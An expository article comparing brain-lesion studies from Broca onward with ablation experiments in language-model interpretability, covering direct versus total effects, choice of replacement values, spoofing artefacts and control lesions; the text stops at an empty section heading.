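# Inferring where a function is located from lesions and ablations, and how redundancy and self-repair interfere

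## What lesions and ablations are, and the parts of a language model

A lesion is damage, accidental or deliberate, to part of a brain or machine, which researchers study for its effects on behaviour. In an ablation, the equivalent for an artificial neural network, a researcher replaces the output of one part with an uninformative value while the network runs, then records what the network can no longer do. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists have used lesions to infer where mental functions are located. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, now use ablations in much the same way on language models. Both groups infer what a part did from what the brain or network can no longer do after that part is damaged.

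### A lesion and an ablation

The most famous lesion case dates from April 1861, when a fifty-year-old man named Leborgne came into the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital. Leborgne had lost his speech twenty-one years earlier. He answered every question with the syllable "tan" and could otherwise say only one swearword. Yet he understood almost everything people said to him, could tell the time from a watch, and could show with his fingers how many years he had been in the hospital. For ten years the loss of speech had been his only symptom; then his right arm and later his right leg became paralysed. He died within a week of coming into Broca's care. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, at least three-quarters of it in the frontal lobe. Since the damage had spread over the years, he had to work out where it began. He inferred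 that it began in the third frontal convolution, the fold that had lost the most tissue, and that it had stayed within the frontal lobe during the ten years when Leborgne's only symptom was the loss of speech. Broca's first short notice of the case, *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, concluded that the frontal lesion had caused the loss of speech. In his full report, he called it "extremely probable" that the faculty of articulate speech had its seat in the frontal lobes, but no more than possible that it resided in one particular fold.

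The caution was wise, because Broca had kept the brain whole for a museum and so could not see how deep the damage ran. In 2007 Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues published magnetic resonance scans of it in *Paul Broca’s historic cases*. The scans showed that the insula, a region of cortex folded in beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, was completely destroyed, as was the whole length of a large fibre bundle connecting the frontal lobe to regions further back. Any of this damage might have caused Leborgne's loss of speech. Strokes pose the same problem, since they tend to damage several neighbouring regions at once. In *Damage to Broca’s area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of neighbouring regions statistically in 134 stroke patients. They found that lasting speech impairment was associated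 with damage to the white matter above the insula, and that damage to Broca's area did not contribute. Critics objected, citing evidence from neurosurgery and electrical stimulation of the cortex among other grounds. Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) defended the result in *Reply*, so 160 years after Leborgne's death specialists still disagreed about what his lesion had shown.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe a comparable experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model predicts how a text continues, and after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" the right continuation is "Mary". They looked for the attention heads that produce this answer. An attention head is a small part of the model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and GPT-2 small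 has 144 of them. At the end of the sentence, head 9.9 draws strongly on the word "Mary". They ran the model on many such sentences and replaced what this head sent to the output with what it had sent for a matching sentence about three other people. The margin by which the right name outscored the wrong one fell sharply.

That experiment cut one route out of the head, whereas a full ablation changes what every later part receives. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the plain version, in which the researcher sets one head's output to zero and compares the model's behaviour with that of the complete model. It likens this to a genetic "knockout". The procedure has changed little since. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports zeroing increasingly large groups of heads, up to half of those in the model, and zeroing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads as a control.

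Broca and Wang's team both compared a system with and without one of its parts and drew a conclusion about the part from the difference. The comparison is much easier to control in a network. The researcher can undo an ablation by restoring the part's original output, and can run the same sentence through the intact and ablated models with nothing else changed. Broca had one dying man and the recollections of the people around him. Reversible lesions are rare in neurology. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, describe how Broca's contemporary Ernest Auburtin pressed lightly with a blade on the exposed frontal lobe of a man who had shot himself. The man's speech stopped mid-word and returned when Auburtin lifted the blade.

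A researcher can also ablate any part of a network, or any combination of parts, while neurologists mostly study lesions caused by disease or accident. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this almost the opposite of ordinary causal research, because the experimenter knows the complete causal structure, down to single parameters, and can read every internal value at once. But the parts have no labels, and nobody has settled whether the right unit to remove is a neuron, a head, a layer or something that cuts across all of them.

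The last difference is how much time the system has to adapt. Leborgne lived with his lesion for twenty-one years. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues included only patients at least three months past their stroke, so that the brain had had time to reorganize. An ablated network does not relearn anything, because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay as they were. If other parts compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair, they do so within the same run, using existing connections.

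### The parts of a transformer

Almost all ablation results on language models concern one design, the transformer. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer.

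An attention layer is a set of attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. In the sentences Wang and colleagues studied, the heads that copy the right name put an average weight of 0.59 on it.

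An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

Everything a part does to the stream is addition. At the last position, just before the model produces its prediction, the residual stream is therefore a plain sum:

$$r = e + \sum_{l}\left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right)$$

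Here *e* is the vector of the original token, $a^l$ is the output of the attention layer in layer *l* (the sum of its heads' outputs), and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP layer. Each later part takes the sum of the terms before it as input, so changing an early term can alter many of the later ones.

Two steps turn this sum into a prediction. The first is the final normalization, which divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, σ. The second multiplies the result by a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary and so yields one score per token, the logit. A standard function, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. If $w_t$ is the vector for token *t*, with some fixed scaling factors folded in, and $c_i$ stands for any one term of the sum above, the logit of *t* is, up to a constant in some models,

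$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i} c_i \cdot w_t$$

As long as σ stays the same, a token's score is the sum of one contribution from each part of the model. This formula is much of the reason the residual stream appeals to interpretability researchers.

A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit, as McGrath and colleagues do, or use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence about the store, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable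 as the wrong one, since the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words, which the logit difference leaves out.

### Direct effect and total effect

There are two ways to measure what a part contributes, and a toy network shows why they differ. The network has three parts, A, B and C, and its output, which can be thought of as a logit difference, is the sum of what they write. On a certain input, A writes 2. B takes A's output as its input and writes half of it, which is 1. C does not depend on A or B, and writes 1. The network's output is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

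If we ablate A by setting its output to 0 and keep B and C frozen at the values they had in the intact network, the output is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, a fall of 2. This is the direct effect of A, which is what A itself adds to the output with all other parts held fixed. If the network instead runs normally after the ablation, B receives 0 and writes 0, so the output is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, a fall of 3. This is the total effect, which is the change in the output when A changes and later parts can respond.

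The extra loss of 1 comes entirely from B. A different rule for B could give almost any total effect without changing the intact network's outputs.

| What B writes | B, intact | B, A ablated | Output, intact | Output, A ablated | Direct effect of ablating A | Total effect of ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half of A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 minus half of A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
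| 3 minus A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

In all four networks A adds 2 to the output. The direct and total effects agree only in the second, where B does not respond to A. In the fourth, an experimenter who ablated A and looked at the output alone would see nothing happen. The total effect is always the direct effect plus whatever change the ablation causes in the contributions of later parts. (With several later parts the changes could cancel, and the two measures would then agree by accident.)

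McGrath and colleagues give the general definitions in the notation of causal inference. Let *Y* be the output, *Z* the part in question, *z′* its replacement value, and *M* all the other parts, whose values in the intact run are *m*. Writing "do" for an intervention that sets a value by force,

$$\text{Total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y$$

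In a transformer, measuring the total effect requires a new run with the replacement in place. Measuring the direct effect takes less computation. The method in *Successor Heads* (2023) is to subtract the head's original output from the residual stream at the very end of the run and add the replacement, so the change doesn't affect the outputs of later layers.

The final normalization is a small complication because σ depends on the whole sum and so changes when any term does. McGrath and colleagues hold σ at its intact value when they compute direct effects. Papers also differ in what they count as "direct". When Wang and colleagues cut the direct route from head 9.9 to the output, they froze only the other attention heads, so their "direct" effects include responses from later MLP layers, which the strict definition leaves out.

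The gap between direct and total effects varies from part to part. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a single head in GPT-2 small and found that most of its effect on the model's prediction error ran along the direct path. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, a much larger model from DeepMind, on multiple-choice questions, and measured the total effects of the 45 parts with the highest direct effects. The total effects tracked the direct effects "only somewhat". The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a very large total effect that came mostly through later heads, which output the letter of the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues found that the gap also depends on a layer's position. In a smaller Chinchilla model, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct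 ones, whereas the last layers had little except direct effects, since hardly anything comes after them.

A ranking of parts by direct effect may not predict the effects of removing them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses direct contributions to rank heads for ablation, but explicitly does not assume that these contributions add up to the true effect of intervening.

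The total effect of an ablation or a lesion is the behaviour of the whole system after it has lost a part and responded to the loss. A localization claim, however, is about what the part did while the system was intact. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues raise this problem for the classic brain cases, where a symptom may come from a distant region that the damage has disturbed, so finding the site of the symptom does not necessarily locate the function. The toy network shows the opposite problem, since a part that contributes half the output can be removed without changing the output. What can we conclude about where a function is located when removing a part changes a behaviour, when it changes only that behaviour, and when it changes nothing?

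## Stating what the ablation is meant to show

"The function is here" can mean at least five different things, and one ablation may support one of them without settling the others. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, for example, draws on the word "Mary" when the model completes the sentence about the drink. Suppose that ablating this head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

### Five claims about one head

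| Claim | Applied to head 9.9 | What we should observe if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The model needs the head to favour the right name | The logit difference falls when we ablate the head |
| Contribution | The head helps to favour the right name in the intact model | In a normal run, what the head writes raises the logit difference, directly or through later parts |
| Specialization | The head serves this behaviour more than others | Ablating the head harms these sentences more than it harms other kinds of text |
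| Operation | The head copies whichever name it attends to | The logit of "John" rises if we force the head's attention onto "John" |
| Exclusivity | No other part copies the name, or could | No other head copies the name in a normal run, and none starts to when head 9.9 is gone |

The supposed result establishes only the first row. Dependence and contribution are different, and either can hold without the other. In the last version of the toy network, part A supplied half of the output and removing it changed nothing, so A contributed although the output did not depend on it. For the reverse case, suppose a head writes the same vector whatever the text is, and a later layer was trained with that vector always present. When a researcher sets the head to zero, the later layer receives input unlike anything in training, its output goes wrong, and the logit difference falls, even though the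 head carried no information about names. One could insist that the head contributed by keeping the later layer in its normal range, but then it contributed just as much to everything else that layer does, and few people mean that when they locate name-copying in a head.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pulled specialization and exclusivity apart in 1955. His starting point was that lesions of both temporal lobes impair visual discrimination. As Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains, this result raises the question of whether other areas are also involved in visual discrimination, which is roughly a question about exclusivity, and a researcher has to lesion those other areas to answer it. It also raises the question of whether the temporal lobes do anything besides visual discrimination. That is a strict version of the specialization question, and it calls for other tasks rather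 than other lesions. (Teuber thought the best evidence on it was a double dissociation, in which two lesions impair opposite tasks.)

In experiments on rats, which Davies quotes from a 1930 paper, Karl Lashley found that destroying the area striata, a visual region of the cortex, abolished the rats' habit of telling bright from dark, while destroying any other region did not. Destroying the area striata also abolished their maze-running habit, but so did destroying any other region of the same size. A researcher who lesioned only the area striata would have found that both habits depended on it, but would have had no way of knowing that the maze habit also depended on other regions while the brightness habit did not.

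We learn even less from an ablation about which operation a part carries out. If ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 2, the head may have been raising the logit of "Mary" by 1.56 or lowering that of "John" by the same amount. Or it may instead have passed later heads a signal about which name occurred twice. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to look at the individual logits and stimulate the head as well as ablate it. The philosopher Carl Craver includes both kinds of intervention in his experiments on constitutive relevance.

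### From the damaged system to the normal one

Neuropsychologists had to reason from damaged systems to intact ones long before anyone ablated a language model, and they were unusually open about the assumptions this required. The clearest statements of those assumptions come from cognitive neuropsychology, which uses the impairments of individual patients to test theories of the normal mind.

One assumption is modularity, the idea that the mind consists of components that each make a somewhat independent contribution to the whole. Davies compares this to modular furniture or a stereo system, and distinguishes it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's more demanding idea of a module. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, add an anatomical version, on which local brain damage can impair one component and leave the others intact. Localization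 needs the anatomical version because the mind's components could be separate while their tissue was so intermingled that every stroke damaged all of them a little. No patient's symptoms would then point to any one component.

Researchers also assume universality, meaning that all neurologically normal people have the same arrangement of components. People may differ in how well a component performs, but completely lacking one counts as an abnormality. No two patients have the same damage, so Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time rather than averaging their scores. Researchers need universality for this approach because a series of single cases can constrain one theory only if all the patients had the same system before their injuries. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* disputes this assumption,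 arguing that differences between patients may reflect how they differed before the damage rather than the effects of the lesion.

The most important assumption here is the one Caramazza called transparency and Max Coltheart later called subtractivity. In Caramazza's words, quoted by Fischer-Baum and Campana, a patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" except for a local modification. Coltheart put it in terms of psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams, where damage can impair or delete boxes and arrows but can't add new ones. Caramazza needed the assumption because if the remaining components reorganized after an injury, the patient's performance would have no clear relation to the normal system, and studying patients would be irrelevant to understanding normal cognition.

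Fischer-Baum and Campana defend subtractivity against the objection that brains reorganize after damage. They reply that subtractivity is about cognitive components, not brain tissue, so a change in the brain refutes it only if the change also produces a substantially different cognitive function. Their main example is reading, which in most people strongly activates a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to written words. Patients with damage there often show unusual activity in the matching region on the right. The function may have moved, or the right hemisphere may always have had a rudimentary ability to read that people don't use while the left side works. In either case, the patient has no new kind of component, so the reorganization doesn't refute subtractivity.

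Inferences about where a function is located are less reliable when patients recover. If the function moved after the damage, the patient reads without the left region, and a researcher will wrongly infer that the left region was never the only one involved. If the right hemisphere could read all along, the same inference is correct, at least about what the right hemisphere could do. Brain scans don't settle which explanation is right, and some of the extra activity seen in them may not help the patient. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite one study in which disrupting right-hemisphere activity with magnetic pulses improved patients' speech, and several in which a second stroke on that side severely damaged the abilities that patients had recovered.

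Locality is the closely related assumption that undamaged components go on functioning as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, defines it this way and traces it to the view that components are informationally encapsulated, meaning that each can use only its own restricted input. If that were so, damage elsewhere would have little opportunity to change what a component does. Farah argued that the assumption is probably false in general, because human information processing is graded, distributed and interactive. She reanalysed impairments in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention and in overt recognition of faces, and found that dropping locality led to a more plausible account of the normal mind in each case.

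Some patients lose their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of objects, which seems to require a separate component for each category. Farah and McClelland (1991) examined an alternative in which memory is divided by sensory and motor channel, with no component reserved for living things. If the parts of such a memory support one another, losing knowledge of what animals look like could also weaken access to other facts about them, even though the component storing those facts is undamaged. A researcher who assumed locality, meaning that undamaged components keep working normally, would take this second deficit as evidence of a second lesion or of a component for animals.

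According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, practitioners treat these assumptions pragmatically, and the best support for them is that the research programme has worked. This is better evidence than it may sound, because some of the findings are also supported by experiments on healthy people, which don't require subtractivity. But it supports the programme as a whole and doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a particular patient. It also lends less support to claims about location, which many researchers in this tradition deliberately set aside.

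### The same assumptions in a trained network

Some of these worries disappear when the lesioned system is a trained network. A claim about GPT-2 small needs no universality assumption, since every copy has the same weights. The lesion is also identical on every run, so Caramazza's reason for refusing to average over patients doesn't apply to an average over 100,000 sentences. Smaller versions of both problems remain. Different sentences may engage different parts of the model, in which case the average describes none of them well. And anyone who extends the claim from GPT-2 small to "language models", or even to a second model with the same design trained from a different random start, needs the universality assumption again.

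Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, stated neuropsychologists' assumptions formally. He treated the mind as a graph whose points are components and whose arrows are the routes along which they pass information. He assumed that the graph has no loops, that every normal person has the same one, and that a damaged person has that graph with some points or arrows deleted. He also assumed that every possible pattern of deletion eventually turns up in some patient. He conceded that the brain undoubtedly has feedback loops. A transformer making a single prediction has none, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Loops return when the model writes a longer text, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Researchers can also make any deletion they choose in a transformer, without waiting for the right patient, although GPT-2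 small's 144 heads allow about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, too many to test them all.

Two of Glymour's other assumptions fit language models poorly. He assumed that a capacity fails whenever any one of its normal pathways is missing, and he set aside cases in which an alternative pathway would be enough. He knew this was unrealistic, but he wanted to find the limits of any possible method, and any limit on the easier problem also applies to the harder one. He also left out connections that inhibit an effect, noting that with such connections an injury could produce new capacities. Language models contain plenty of inhibition. For example, the head examined in *Copy Suppression* lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if that word has already appeared in the text, so removing the head can improve the model's answer.

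Whether modularity and locality hold in a network has to be tested. Heads and layers are separate parts by design, but the design doesn't guarantee that a function will fit inside one of them. Encapsulation, the basis for locality in Farah's account, already looks doubtful because all the parts share one residual stream.

Locality also has a weak reading that is easy to confuse with the strong one. Davies says that undamaged components continue to operate as before, so far as the damage to the other component allows. A frozen network automatically satisfies locality in this weak sense, because ablating a head doesn't change the other heads' weights. All four versions of part B in the toy network satisfy it too, since B follows the same rule before and after the ablation, yet in three of them the total effect differed from what A had been adding. A researcher can read a part's contribution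 from the total effect of ablating it only if locality holds in the strong sense, where the later parts' outputs stay as they were, and frozen weights don't ensure that.

Subtractivity also has two parts. Since an ablated network relearns nothing, a function can't have moved in the way it may have in a patient who recovers the ability to read. But the surviving parts may still do something they didn't do before. If another head starts to copy the name "Mary" only after head 9.9 is ablated, as happens in self-repair, the damaged model is no longer the normal one minus a head in the sense that a localization claim requires. A defender of subtractivity could cite Davies, who points out that a patient may compensate by making new use of intact components, and that this alone doesn't call the assumption into question. That reply saves the assumption but does little to support the inference, because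 the effect of the ablation will still understate what head 9.9 was doing.

### Specifying the function

An ablation can't locate a function until the researcher has said what the function is. Here are three descriptions of the task in the sentence about the store.

The broadest description is a task score, such as the average logit difference over a collection of sentences or the percentage of sentences in which the right name is more probable than the wrong one. These two scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an ablation cuts the logit difference on a sentence from 3.56 to 1.5. The right name, "Mary", goes from about 35 times as probable as the wrong one to about 4.5 times as probable. By the first score the model depends on the ablated part, but the second score doesn't change, because "Mary" is still the more probable name.

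A behaviour on a set of inputs is more definite. For example, given a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them, the model favours the other. The inputs have to distinguish this behaviour from simpler ones. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct name is also the first name. If every sentence followed that pattern, a model that copied the first name would get them all right, and a researcher might locate first-name copying while believing they had located the intended behaviour. Adding sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and still repeat John separates the two behaviours, because the correct name then comes second.

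The narrowest description is a computational step, such as "copy the name that this head attends to". Head 9.9 is a good candidate for that step but a poor one for choosing which name to copy, which Wang and colleagues traced largely to heads in earlier layers that steer its attention. Ablating those earlier heads would also lower the task score, since the score depends on both groups. So "identifying the recipient is located in head 9.9" is wrong even if the experiment went well.

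Glymour ran into the same difficulty with a standard diagram of how people process words, whose only output was a box marked "speech". Some patients can repeat a spoken word but can't recognize it, and others recognize it without understanding it, so he wanted separate outputs for repeating a word, repeating it with recognition and repeating it with understanding. He defined a capacity as a pair (*I*, *U*), where *U* is an output and *I* is the set of inputs relevant to it. He counted the experimenter's instructions among the inputs. They matter because a person looking at a cup will use different pathways depending on whether they are told to name it or draw it, so "responding to the cup" isn't yet a capacity anyone could locate.

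Lashley's experiments on rats show how a loose description of a function can mislead. Rats did much worse in a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, whichever part was destroyed. In a simpler maze, rats that had lost as much as 50 per cent performed as before. The two mazes would have led a researcher trying to locate "maze running" to opposite conclusions about whether it depends on the cortex.

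## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

A researcher running an ablation has to choose how large a part to remove, at which words and on which sentences to remove it, what to put in place of its output, and how to score the result. "We ablated head 9.9" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of transformers and found that no two had made the same choices.

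### The part, the position and the sentences

A researcher can ablate a layer, a head, a neuron, or a single direction, meaning only the component of an output vector that points one way. Ablating a larger part has a larger effect but locates the function less precisely. At the extreme, restoring the entire residual stream at one layer gives no information about location, because the later layers have no other input. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studied a transformer that predicts values in tables. They ran it on corrupted data, restored the residual stream at one layer to its normal value, and recovered nearly all of the correct output whichever layer they chose. They took this as a sign that the information was widely distributed, but any transformer would give the same result.

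Directions are the most precise option, but they can fail. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts how Makelov and colleagues showed that changing one direction can alter the output through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

A researcher can also cut a single connection, or edge, so that one later part receives the replacement and the others still receive the original. This matters most in work on circuits, which are sets of parts and edges that researchers believe carry out a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in this test was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the circuit's parts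 than when they kept only the circuit's own edges, so a claim about edges needs a test that cuts edges.

The choice of which positions to ablate is easy to overlook. Head 9.9 does its name copying at the end of the sentence, so ablating it only there preserves whatever it does at earlier words. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, leave the first position intact in every ablation because it holds a filler token that is the same for every text, and heads may attend to it when no other token stands out. They also pool the late positions when computing averages, because sentences differ in length. Only the longest sentence reaches the last position, so the average there would be that sentence's own output, and substituting it would remove nothing.

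The choice of inputs can change which part looks important. When Gupta and colleagues gave their model data following the rule *a* × *b* + *c*, the most damaging head to ablate was in layer 0. When the target was the square of a sum of fifty numbers, the most damaging head was in layer 16, though ablating the layer 0 head did nearly as much damage. On the name sentences, Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit scored higher when the correct name came second than when it came first.

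### The replacement value

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input *x*, and $M_A(x, a)$ its output when we force part *A* to write *a*. In the intact model *A* writes $A(x)$. The four standard replacements are

$$\text{zero: } a = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } a = \mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$$

$$\text{resample: } a = A(x'),\ \ x' \text{ drawn independently of } x$$

$$\text{optimal: } a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

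Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's probabilities closest to the intact model's, as measured by KL divergence.

No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement is drawn from a set of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs and can't be lower than that of the best one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looks for the optimal constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

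Many studies instead use a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and treat it as only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original sentence.

Adding numbers to the earlier example of a head whose output hardly varies shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose the head writes 10.1 on one sentence and 9.9 on another. A later neuron takes the head's output, adds 1.5 from other heads, and subtracts 8. It writes the result, or 0 if the result is negative, and this output is the logit difference.

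| Replacement | Head writes (two sentences) | Logit difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 and 9.9 | 3.6 and 3.4 | 3.5 |
| zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| mean | 10 and 10 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 |
| resample (each gets the other's value) | 9.9 and 10.1 | 3.4 and 3.6 | 3.5 |

The head looks vital under zero ablation, which removes the entire logit difference, but unimportant under mean ablation, which changes the difference by at most 0.1 for either sentence. Both results are correct because the neuron depends on the head's output but not on any variation in it. The neuron learned to subtract 8 while the head was supplying about 10, so it depends on an input near 10. The head supplies that amount whatever the sentence is, so its output carries almost no information about who receives the drink.

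Miller and colleagues found the same disagreement in a tiny transformer whose workings they knew because it was compiled from a written program. At each character, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one edge only for the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. The edge therefore looks unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the zero-ablation answer, and none had fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling answer, and each got a perfect score.

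### The output measure

Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's predictions, while many other studies compare it with the right answers. The two comparisons can give opposite results. If a head usually pushes the model towards a mistake, removing it improves the score against the right answers but counts as damage when measured against the intact model's predictions. Comparing with the right answers is suitable for testing whether the model needs the head to do the task well, while comparing with the intact model's predictions is suitable for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

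Even the order of averaging can change the score. Suppose the intact logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and an ablation changes them to 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, so 67% of the intact difference remains. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Percentages are also unstable when the denominator is small. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) reports a ratio that became extremely large because the gap in its denominator was only 0.00485.

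### When the replacement breaks later parts

In the neuron example, nearly all of the loss under zero ablation came from an unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. The main artefact in ablation experiments is that the measured loss mixes the effect of missing information with the effect of a disruptive replacement.

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Suppose a model must choose between two answers and only part *A* has the information about which is right. If we delete that information, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert *A*'s output from an input for which the other answer is right, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. This replacement is an ordinary value of *A*, so using ordinary values doesn't prevent spoofing.

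Ordinary values can also combine into a vector that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural vectors must eventually produce such a vector, given enough replacements. For example, if the natural vectors are pairs of numbers with a length of at most 1, then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both natural, but replacing the first vector's last coordinate with the second's gives (0.9, 0.9), whose length is 1.27. Means have a similar problem. If a head's outputs all lie on a ring, their mean falls in the empty space inside it.

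According to Li and Janson, researchers can hardly avoid unusual states altogether, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value. Changing one neuron and leaving the rest nearly always produces a combination of values that is new to the model. Many such changes are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later parts of the model.

To estimate how much of the loss is disruption, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the name task. The average damage was 0.058 under zero ablation, 0.056 under resampling, 0.041 under mean ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation. All four methods remove everything a head or layer conveys about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute all the damage above the optimal value to spoofing.

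That reasoning is sound for information about the input, but the optimal value has its own weakness. A constant tuned to minimize damage may push the model onto a route it doesn't normally use, and the ablation then understates what the part was doing. Li and Janson concede this, but reply that a model is unlikely to keep many dormant mechanisms because they would waste capacity. That isn't very reassuring, because researchers have found self-repair in GPT-2 small on this same task. The damage measured with the optimal value is therefore better read as a lower bound on how much the part matters.

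### Telling disruption from missing information

The cheapest check is to repeat the ablation with other replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main zero-ablation experiments with means for this reason, since nothing makes zero a neutral value for a model. A loss that persists under all four replacements, including the optimal one, is good evidence that the part carried information. A loss that appears only under zero ablation points to a constant or to disruption. Occasionally zero ablation even raises the logit of the right answer, an effect that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace to the final normalization. (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat the standard methods as uncalibrated doses of one intervention.)

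Researchers can also measure how far the replacement lies from the part's normal outputs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of the part's normal variation in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the part's mean output and Σ its covariance matrix. The library flags any value with *D* above 2 and calls it pernicious if the effect on the output is also large. This test is a useful warning, but it is not reliable enough to settle whether a value is suitable. The mean always has a distance of 0, even when the part's outputs form a ring and the mean lies in the empty middle. A fixed threshold of 2 is too strict in high dimensions, since ordinary draws from a 64-dimensional normal distribution lie about 8 units from the mean. A large effect may just mean that the part is important.

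A control lesion tests whether removing any comparable amount of the model would do the same harm. Lashley used this kind of control in rats when he compared damage to the visual area with damage of the same size elsewhere. In a network, researchers remove the same number of parts or edges, chosen at random. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), cutting every edge of the circuits for the name task left a median accuracy of 0.52 across eight models, while cutting the same number of random edges left 0.98. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* also compares zeroing a 250-edge circuit with zeroing 250 random edges.

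Cutting the same number of random edges is a weak control. Many random edges carry little signal, so cutting them may disturb the model far less than cutting edges that carry a lot. A stronger control would also match the edges' layers and the size of the change to the residual stream.

Testing unrelated tasks provides a further check. If ablating a head ruins name-copying, arithmetic and ordinary text prediction alike, the replacement may have broken something they all use, or the head may really serve all three, so general damage alone doesn't prove an artefact. If only name-copying gets worse, widespread disruption is much less plausible.

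### How much the findings change

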